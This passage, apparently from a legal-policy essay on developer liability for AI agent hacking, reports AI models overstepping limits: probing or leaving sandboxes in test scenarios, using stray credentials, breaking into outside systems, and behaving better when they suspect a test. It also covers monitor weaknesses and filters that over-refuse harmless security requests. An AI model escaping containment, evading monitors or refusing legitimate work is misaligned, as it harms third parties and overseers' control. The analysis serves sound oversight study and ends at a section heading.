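The newer models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Anthropic ran the test without the safeguards its products have, and says the rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use. Misbehavior seems much rarer there. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

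The improvement may not hold when nothing looks like a test. The newer models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Anthropic cannot tell whether this suspicion causes the restraint or both come from training. It credits part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this does not fully explain Mythos 5.2's result. A laboratory that doesn't know why a model improved can't be confident that the next one will be as good.

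A model can also do well on a general assessment and still have a specific weakness. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. That assessment covered many kinds of behavior, so it does not contradict the 39%. But a developer who relied on it alone would have had little idea of what the model might do in a leaky sandbox.

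Bad training can make a model more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly so far. The company had frozen changes to its practice environments for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. Such a freeze sets back a laboratory that is racing its competitors, but it also tends to produce a better model.

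Training a model to refuse has a more obvious drawback. In Anthropic's tests of security-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Developers can reinforce training by telling the agent the rules. O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions. Among other things, the rules banned using credentials unrelated to the task and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access it needed. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. The newer models then tried in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still tried in nearly a quarter.

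Anthropic now advises evaluators to phrase the rule as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A false statement about the environment may lead a model to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic suspects this happened in its own incidents.

Written rules cost almost nothing, so a developer would struggle to justify omitting them, but they are not enough by themselves. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells customers, in the documentation for its managed agents, that model behavior is not a security control. A prosecutor could quote that statement against any developer who relied on the model's good behavior alone.

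### Filters on requests and answers

Filters, the classifiers that screen requests and answers, mostly address misuse. They can block a request that looks dangerous or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, passes risky requests to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

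Filters let through some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Making a filter stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* measured both errors for chemical weapons and similar dangers, but not for hacking. On 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running the model by about 24%.

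At a success rate of 4.4%, 44 of every 1,000 attempts would still succeed, and a determined attacker can keep trying. So developers also look for patterns across a customer's requests. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's latest safeguards do this, and most customers have to let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Some businesses dislike that, and Anthropic is testing a version that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

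The filters on the strongest models have been much more intrusive than those in the 2025 paper. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's filters fire on about 5% of a user's ordinary requests. These filters also cover biology and some AI research, so only part of that 5% concerns hacking. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has accepted wrongly blocking some safe requests in order to miss very few dangerous ones. In a reply about biology filters, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the number of safe requests blocked is still significant despite months of work on the problem.

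In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. If so, more than half of the security requests the old filters blocked did not need blocking. Under the cost-benefit test, this could count against a developer or in its favor. A court might ask why a company with crude filters had not improved them, or it might accept that a company had loosened its filters because they were doing so little good.

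Filters also protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had built the safeguard, but for eleven months it did not notice, or did not fix, a large gap in coverage. A jury would probably find that harder to forgive than a filter's misclassification of a difficult request.

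Handing requests to a weaker model does not fully solve the problem either. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic thinks the larger danger is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, not just writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). A filter that checks only for exploits could therefore miss an attacker who asks for help planning an attack or sorting stolen files.

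### Dual use and trusted access

Filters block legitimate security work because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it and a criminal can use it. Defenders also often need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a benchmark. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model had roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. A filter strict enough to stop a criminal from using the model to find vulnerabilities in Firefox would also have stopped Mozilla from doing so.

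A penetration test is an attack that looks for weaknesses, and it would be a crime without the permission of the system's owner. A filter usually can't verify that permission from the text of a request, since a criminal can lie about having it. So developers have started to look at the customer as well as the request.

Through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, organizations that do useful security work can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong security and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Fable's filters block penetration testing and exploit writing, but Mythos customers can do both.

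Anthropic also lets business customers outside the program use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. These customers get much of the defensive benefit without unrestricted use of the model. This seems like a good design for a small company that needs to check its own code but would have trouble proving it is a security firm.

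Trusted access can also help defenders get ahead of attackers. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for defensive work until June, when it made one generally available with stronger safeguards. By his account, many companies secured their systems in the meantime, and Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months. Those are one executive's estimates, but Anthropic certainly lost something by delaying.

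There are good arguments against making such programs a legal requirement. Large security firms can prove who they are much more easily than volunteers who maintain free software, though the volunteers' code may run on millions of machines. Customers may have to reveal sensitive details about their work. There is also little evidence that identity checks stop criminals. Anthropic has published little about how often it admits the wrong people, and a verified company may still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

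Identity checks do not prevent hacking that no user asked for. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which is about as trustworthy a customer as a laboratory could have. Trusted customers receive models with fewer filters, so they need stronger containment than ordinary customers. When Anthropic reduces the security filters on an unreleased model, it now requires outside testers to follow a set of practices, and it is writing similar rules for partners with access to Mythos 5.

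### Sandboxes and limits on network access

A sandbox restricts which files an agent can use and which network destinations it can reach. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they can hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. A criminal who runs an agent would not put it in a sandbox, or would give the sandbox access to the target, so this safeguard mainly protects against unprompted hacking.

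Sandboxes differ in strength. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) lists the kinds that Siren covers. Some use namespaces, a Linux feature that hides parts of a computer from a program. Others use containers, which package a program with its own files but may still share the computer's operating system. Virtual machines imitate a separate computer with its own operating system, which usually isolates a program better but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

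The incidents of 2026 show three ways in which a sandbox can fail to protect outsiders:

- Someone leaves it open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests with Irregular.
- Someone opens it on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.
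- The agent finds an unknown flaw in a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

The first two are easy to prevent with existing technology. Anthropic now tells its evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access by default, to allow a connection only to the model, and to verify this setup before every evaluation. It also wants them to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

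Unknown flaws are harder to guard against. A developer can reduce the risk by putting one sandbox inside another, or by asking the model, under close supervision, to look for weaknesses before the real test. Anthropic does both to some extent, but neither method can prove that a sandbox has no flaws. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

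How much usefulness an agent loses without internet access depends on its job. A hacking test can usually run offline, but a coding agent can't download the packages it needs, and a shopping agent is useless. For these products, a developer can allow connections only to the destinations that the task requires. But, as Exame points out, permission to connect to a destination covers everything the agent might do there. An agent that needs to download from a software registry might also be able to publish there.

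Anthropic's experience suggests that heavy spending on security does not replace basic checks. In a company-wide security drive that began in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By the company's own account, this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The July disclosures concerned those evaluations.

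### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Agents need credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to do useful work. A safer credential opens only what the task requires and expires soon afterward. An invoice-sorting agent with a key that can read one folder for an hour can do much less damage than one with an administrator's password, whether it acts on its own or under a criminal's control.

Developers can also keep the key from the agent by having another program hold it outside the sandbox and attach it to approved requests. The agent can then use a service without seeing the key. Anthropic's rules for evaluators require them to keep the keys to the model outside the test environment. Within the company, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to its models' weights or to customers' data.

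Siren shows why stray credentials are a problem. In a typical bad case, according to Clubic, the model read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, assuming its task allowed this. The test did not measure how much it would have helped to limit the access that credentials gave. Still, security engineers adopted the principle of giving each user and program as little access as possible decades before AI agents, and there is no obvious reason to exempt agents.

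Narrow, short-lived credentials make long tasks more awkward. Agents lose time when a key expires halfway through a job, and someone has to work out in advance what access each job requires. Companies often give agents too much access because it is easier, but convenience is a weak excuse after the summer of 2026. Narrow credentials also can't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw that requires no password.

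### Human approval

A developer can make an agent stop and ask a person for approval before it does something risky. This mainly guards against unprompted hacking. It does little to prevent misuse, because a criminal using the agent will approve the attack.

Approval works badly if the agent asks too often. Exame reports that Anthropic recognizes the problem of fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests pay less attention to what they approve. If an agent runs 2,000 commands a day and a person takes ten seconds to check each one, the checks take more than five and a half hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If only 20 of the commands are risky enough to need approval, the checks take less than four minutes, and the person has time to check each one more carefully.

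The developer has to decide which actions have a high impact. Deleting data, connecting to an unfamiliar system and using an administrator's password are good candidates. Sandboxes help because people don't need to approve actions that stay within safe limits.

Experts also make mistakes when reviewing alarms. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. Human review is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, especially if the developer measures reviewers by how quickly they process alarms.

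Software can do some of the checking instead. Anthropic's auto mode has a program review each action before it runs, so the agent needs to ask a person less often. O’Rahilly and Kaviani combined auto mode with the written rules and tools for reporting flaws in the sandbox. 杨 reports that unjustified use of the bait fell to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

These results are excellent, but they do not rule out misbehavior in practice. A model that misbehaves in none of 1,700 independent trials could still plausibly have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 0.2%, which would mean up to 20 incidents in 10,000 similar runs. Anthropic says that these measures do not replace a properly configured and patched sandbox.

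### Monitoring and logs

Monitoring helps with both risks. An offline monitor reviews records of an agent's work afterward, while a real-time monitor checks each step as it happens. Only a real-time monitor can stop an attack in progress, but it slows the agent down and works with less information.

Monitoring is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 involves an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10 million runs it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Nobody could read all of those carefully, so developers usually add a second stage that discards most of the false alarms before a person reviews the remaining alerts.

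Anthropic uses this design for the agents its own staff use. According to rud.is (2026), which examined the company's August risk report, only about half of the text that passed through agent software reached a monitor. A second stage selected about 50 cases a week for human review. Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

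Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

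METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Despite these limits, METR is better placed to judge than most outsiders, and its reasoning is awkward for a developer in court. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be quite capable of breaking into a hospital, so a low overall risk rating is weak evidence that the developer's safeguards against ordinary hacking were reasonable.

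Evaluations were a particular gap in Anthropic's monitoring. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Since the incidents, it has added a real-time classifier to its internal evaluations. If a model aggressively probes the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

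Logs let a developer find attacks that its monitors missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions. That search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion among them, which dated from January. It then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

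A developer without those records could not have done any of this. Storing them costs little compared with training a leading model. Customers have a legitimate interest in keeping their data private, but that interest hardly applies to a laboratory's own hacking tests, so a laboratory has very little excuse for not logging them.

### Stopping the agent and telling the victims

Once a developer detects an attack, it can end the run, cancel the agent's credentials and cut its network access. If a customer is responsible, the developer can also close that customer's account. These steps work against both risks if the developer controls the computers the agent runs on. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot take them when others run the model on their own computers.

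An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt harmless work. In a test, this wastes only a little time because the evaluator can start again. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system is more serious. A developer may reasonably prefer to pause such an agent and call someone, unless it is clearly attacking something.

Stopping an entire class of work is much more disruptive. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. This response seems proportionate for a laboratory that had just discovered its containment didn't work, but it would be excessive after every false alarm.

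Notifying victims can greatly reduce the harm from a break-in, though it does not prevent one, because they can then change passwords, fix the vulnerability and check what the agent took. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four incidents. The organization affected in January must have gone about seven months without notice, since Anthropic did not discover that intrusion until August. A law requiring prompt notice would therefore achieve little unless developers were also required to look for intrusions.

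Giving notice costs little, but it exposes the developer to lawsuits and bad publicity. Courts should not count that exposure as a burden when they decide what was reasonable. Otherwise, a company that had done more harm would have a better excuse for keeping quiet.

### Which omissions are hardest to defend

A few measures take so little effort that a developer who left them out would have a weak defense, at least if its agent can hack well. Published measurements isolate the effect of only one of these measures, written rules. The case for the others rests on the incidents and on ordinary security practice.

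| Measure | Why it is hard to defend leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Verifying that a hacking test has no unintended internet access | Takes little effort, and would probably have prevented Anthropic's four intrusions |
| Stating the agent's limits as instructions | Costs almost nothing, and cut attempts to leave the sandbox by at least 68% in Siren |
| Giving the agent only the credentials it needs | Long-established practice that limits the damage from both misuse and unprompted hacking |
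| An alarm that can stop a hacking test | The technology exists, and a false alarm costs only a repeated run |
| Keeping and searching logs of hacking tests, and notifying victims | Raises few privacy concerns, and lets victims limit their losses |

The other measures are more disputed, though mostly over how much of each to require. Hardly anyone would defend offering a model as capable as Mythos to the public with no filters. But experts can reasonably disagree about whether a filter should block 1% of security requests or 10%. A stricter filter is not always safer, since it may block defenders' requests and leave flaws unpatched. Courts should therefore ask how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure both.

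Identity checks are a sensible way to give defenders more access than the general public gets, but nobody has shown how many attacks they prevent. Human approval is clearly worthwhile for a handful of dangerous actions but probably useless for thousands of routine ones. Monitoring all of a customer's work may catch more attacks, but some customers won't accept the loss of privacy.

Protection against unknown sandbox flaws is the hardest safeguard to classify. A second layer of isolation is well worth having when testing a leading model's hacking skills, and its absence would be hard to excuse after the Hugging Face incident. For a startup's invoice agent, a well-configured commercial sandbox with a short list of permitted destinations is probably enough.

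## Published standards a court could use as a yardstick

To help a jury decide whether a developer's monitoring or sandbox was good enough, lawyers on both sides will offer documents that AI companies and governments have published as a comparison. Like industry custom, a voluntary standard is usually only evidence of what reasonable care requires. A statute carries more weight because, in many states, a company that breaks a safety law without an excuse is automatically negligent if the law aims to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Obeying the law is not a complete defense, though, since a careful company might have done more.

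### The White House accord

The document closest to the developer rule is a one-page accord that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The first is a set of internal controls meant partly to ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The other three are an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

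Read literally, the promise about hacking is stricter than the developer rule, because any hack would break it, no matter how good the company's safeguards were. A court would more likely treat it as a promise to try to prevent hacks.

Nobody can enforce the accord. According to Krishnan, Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

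The accord is also vague. It appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The six companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

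Those minimum standards could become a useful yardstick if they are specific and the companies publish them. Until then, the accord is most useful to prosecutors as an admission, because its signers described the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them. A signer that still had no outside auditor in the summer of 2027 would struggle to convince a jury that audits were an unreasonable burden.

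### The laboratories' own frameworks

Most leading laboratories have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities, set thresholds for some of them, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. The 2025 versions took quite different approaches to hacking.

| Framework | Threshold for hacking ability | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards before release |
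| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Safeguards and a review before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Automating a complete break-in to a company network with best-practice protection | No release until Meta had reduced the risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No formal threshold | Further study of the ability |

Companies revise these documents often, so a court would need the version that applied on the day of the hack.

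The thresholds are good evidence of what a developer knew. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model above the threshold in the table, which it calls "High". After that, the company could hardly deny knowing that the model could hack.

The frameworks are much less helpful on safeguards. OpenAI's version required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard about as vague as "reasonable". It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that shut down one hospital would fall far short of that threshold, so a company could follow its framework and still have poor protection against ordinary break-ins.

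Timing is another weakness. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needed those safeguards before deployment, and only the higher "Critical" level also required them during development. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has made these frameworks legally binding since January 2026. It requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation.

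The law covers hacking directly, but only on a large scale. A framework must address "catastrophic risk", which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither, as far as anyone has reported.

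Governor Gavin Newsom wants to close that gap. On September 18 he ordered state officials and outside experts to recommend several changes, including a definition that covers "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The experts would also consider whether independent organizations should verify the companies' frameworks. Their recommendations were due by November 16, and the legislature would still have to change the law.

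For now, SB 53 requires companies to keep promises whose content they mostly choose. If two laboratories run the same careless test but only one has promised to isolate its test machines, only that laboratory has broken its framework. Breach of a framework is therefore a poor measure of negligence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law and that its drafters traded away safety and liability provisions.

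### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed than either the accord or SB 53. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, who agree to assess four risks in particular, including "cyber offence" and loss of control. They must test their models, usually let independent evaluators examine them, and monitor them for problems after release. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they must report it within five days of finding out.

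Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. However, companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which does bind those that offer such models in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

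An American court would not enforce the code but could use it as evidence of what is feasible. A laboratory that already reports breaches within five days in Europe cannot easily claim that this would be too difficult in the United States.

The code is still much less definite about how safe a model must be. Each developer sets its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. The levels should be measurable, but the code does not specify numbers for them.

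### Guidance from US agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies have published guidance on adopting AI agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarizes the guidance's main recommendations as governance, human oversight, least-privilege access (giving an agent only the access its task requires), logging, monitoring, auditability and clear accountability.

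The guidance does not bind private companies. It addresses organizations that adopt agents more than those that build them, but a laboratory that runs its own agents does both. If the government advises a dentist's office to log what its agent does, a jury will expect at least as much from the company that trained the model. The recommendations count heavily against a developer that kept no logs, but they are too general to help much in deciding how soon someone should have read the logs.

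In 2023, NIST, the federal standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It covers everything from bias to security, so it contains no test for whether an agent is adequately contained. NIST began work on standards for agents in early 2026 by requesting public comments on how to secure them.

### What pending bills would add

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to publish guidance that is more specific to agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would cover four tasks:

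- keeping a continuous inventory of the agents on an organization's systems
- verifying who built and who operates each agent
- monitoring agents in real time, including for data theft and for behavior outside their approved limits
- revoking an agent's access at any time

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the guidance should cover how to evaluate agents' security and how to produce tamper-proof logs. Such logs would help courts as well as engineers, because an agent with broad access to a system may be able to delete an ordinary log and destroy the best evidence of what it did.

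The guidance would be voluntary for most organizations, although the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet it. Like the CISA guidance, it mainly concerns organizations with agents on their networks. A hospital could use it to spot a strange agent, but a laboratory would have to adapt it to a test in which the agent is supposed to attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps in an emergency, or to slow a model down. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill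 switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

A duty to be able to stop a model is very useful to a court because an inspector can test whether the developer can switch the model off. But a switch helps only once someone has noticed the problem, so a developer with an excellent one could still learn about a break-in from the victim.

A third House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. All three House bills, like the Hawley-Murphy bill, will lapse in January unless they become law first. Even if the next Congress passed the Stop Rogue AI Act quickly, NIST's guidance might not appear until 2028.

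### Why companies may promise less

A company's own promises can be used against it. If a company publishes a policy that a person will review every serious alert within an hour, and its agent breaks into a bank's systems while an alert sits unread for a day, the policy is powerful evidence for the bank. It suggests that the company knew the precaution was worthwhile and thought it could afford it. The Federal Trade Commission might also call the broken promise deceptive, and California might treat it as a violation of SB 53. A competitor that promised only "appropriate monitoring" would avoid these problems, even if its alerts went unread for a week.

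So lawyers have good reason to advise developers to be vague. SB 53 does not remove that incentive, because it requires a framework but does not specify how strict most of it must be.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store, and the jury had seen the company's safety manual. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned the verdict in her favor because the jury instructions had invited jurors to treat the manual as the legal standard. A company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and failing to meet its own higher standard is not necessarily negligent.

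That seems the right approach for AI companies too. A jury should be able to consider a broken promise as evidence that a safeguard was practical, then decide for itself whether a reasonable developer would have used it. This reduces the penalty for making ambitious promises but does not eliminate it, since jurors may think less of a company that ignored its own rules.

Companies have already made their frameworks more flexible. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Competition seems to have been the main reason in both cases, so they show that companies can weaken or drop a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient, but not that fear of lawsuits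 makes companies promise less.

A mandatory minimum would help here because no company could promise less, though companies could still promise only the minimum.

### Should compliance create a presumption?

Some legislators want to reward companies that meet a recognized standard. Under an early version of California's SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had exercised reasonable care if an approved private organization had certified it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). A plaintiff could still have tried to rebut that presumption by proving carelessness.

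Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* makes the case that this approach would let developers know in advance what they had to do and give them a reason to reduce risks before a lawsuit forced them to. An auditor who has spent a month inside a laboratory may also judge its sandboxes better than jurors who have listened to rival experts for a week.

A rebuttable presumption changes little by itself, however, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Most of its practical effect, and most of its danger, depends on how hard the law makes it to rebut, for example by requiring clear and convincing evidence.

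California eventually chose a weaker rule. Under the version of SB 813 that Newsom signed in September 2026, the fact that a company performed an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from its model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A court would probably have admitted that evidence without the law. The state has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for approving auditors, so nobody can yet say how demanding the audits will be.

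Hawley would probably dislike a presumption based on industry-written standards. At the September hearing, he criticized AI executives who warn that their technology might threaten humanity while backing measures that, he said, would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help draft the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said, according to MeriTalk.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Each will hire its own auditor, so a company can look for a lenient one. If a good audit shielded the company from lawsuits, the industry would in effect set its own legal duties. Joint standards also carry an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

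But some of the companies' proposals are strict. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for hacking and loss of control, with the government able to block a release. Anthropic's proposed rules would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and let them publish criticism. These proposals could still favor large companies, which can afford testing more easily than small ones.

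Hawley's position could also leave companies with a good deal of influence over the standard, even though no one gave it to them. If the final bill leaves "reasonable safeguards" undefined and no government body defines the term, courts will look at what the industry does and what it has written down, because there will be little else to look at. The best way to prevent this is for a public body such as NIST to write the standard, with companies advising but not voting. Conformity could then count as strong evidence of reasonable care, but it should not create a presumption that is difficult to rebut until the standard has been shown to work.

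### Where the documents agree

The documents overlap considerably on which kinds of safeguard a developer should have. They are much vaguer about how well each one should work.

| Measure | Documents that call for it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | White House accord, EU code, CISA guidance, Stop Rogue AI Act | What share of attacks a monitor should catch, and how fast |
| Outside evaluation | White House accord, EU code, FRONTIER Act | Which hacking tests to run, and what counts as failing |
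| Limits on an agent's access | CISA guidance, Stop Rogue AI Act | How much access is too much for a given task |
| Records of what agents did | CISA guidance, Stop Rogue AI Act, AI Kill Switch Act | How often someone should search them |
| Reporting of incidents | SB 53, EU code, AI Kill Switch Act | How small a break-in a developer should report |

(The entries for the three bills rely on their sponsors' descriptions and press reports, and the final texts could be more precise.)

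The firm numbers in these documents mostly concern matters such as which companies a law covers, how soon they must report an incident, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. No document states, for example, that a monitor must stop 95% of simulated break-outs within a minute, or that a model may leave its sandbox in at most one test in 1,000.

The Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would require an organization applying to verify AI models to define an acceptable level of mitigation for each risk, with measurable outcomes, baselines, targets and methods of measurement. This would be a real improvement on the terms "robust" and "appropriate", though a company might then train its models to pass the chosen test without making them much safer elsewhere.

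Without figures like these, the existing standards will be most persuasive against a developer that left out a whole kind of safeguard. A developer with no monitoring would fall short of the White House accord, the EU code and the CISA guidance. If a developer's monitor worked but missed one attack in ten, the same documents would give the jury almost no help.

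## The rule applied to two hacking incidents

Published standards are vague about how well a safeguard must work, so a case under the developer rule would depend heavily on its facts. Two incidents have left enough public evidence to try the rule out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. In 2025, spies used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations. The bill is only a proposal and could not apply to past conduct, so this is a thought experiment about how each company would have fared under the rule as summarized.

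### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

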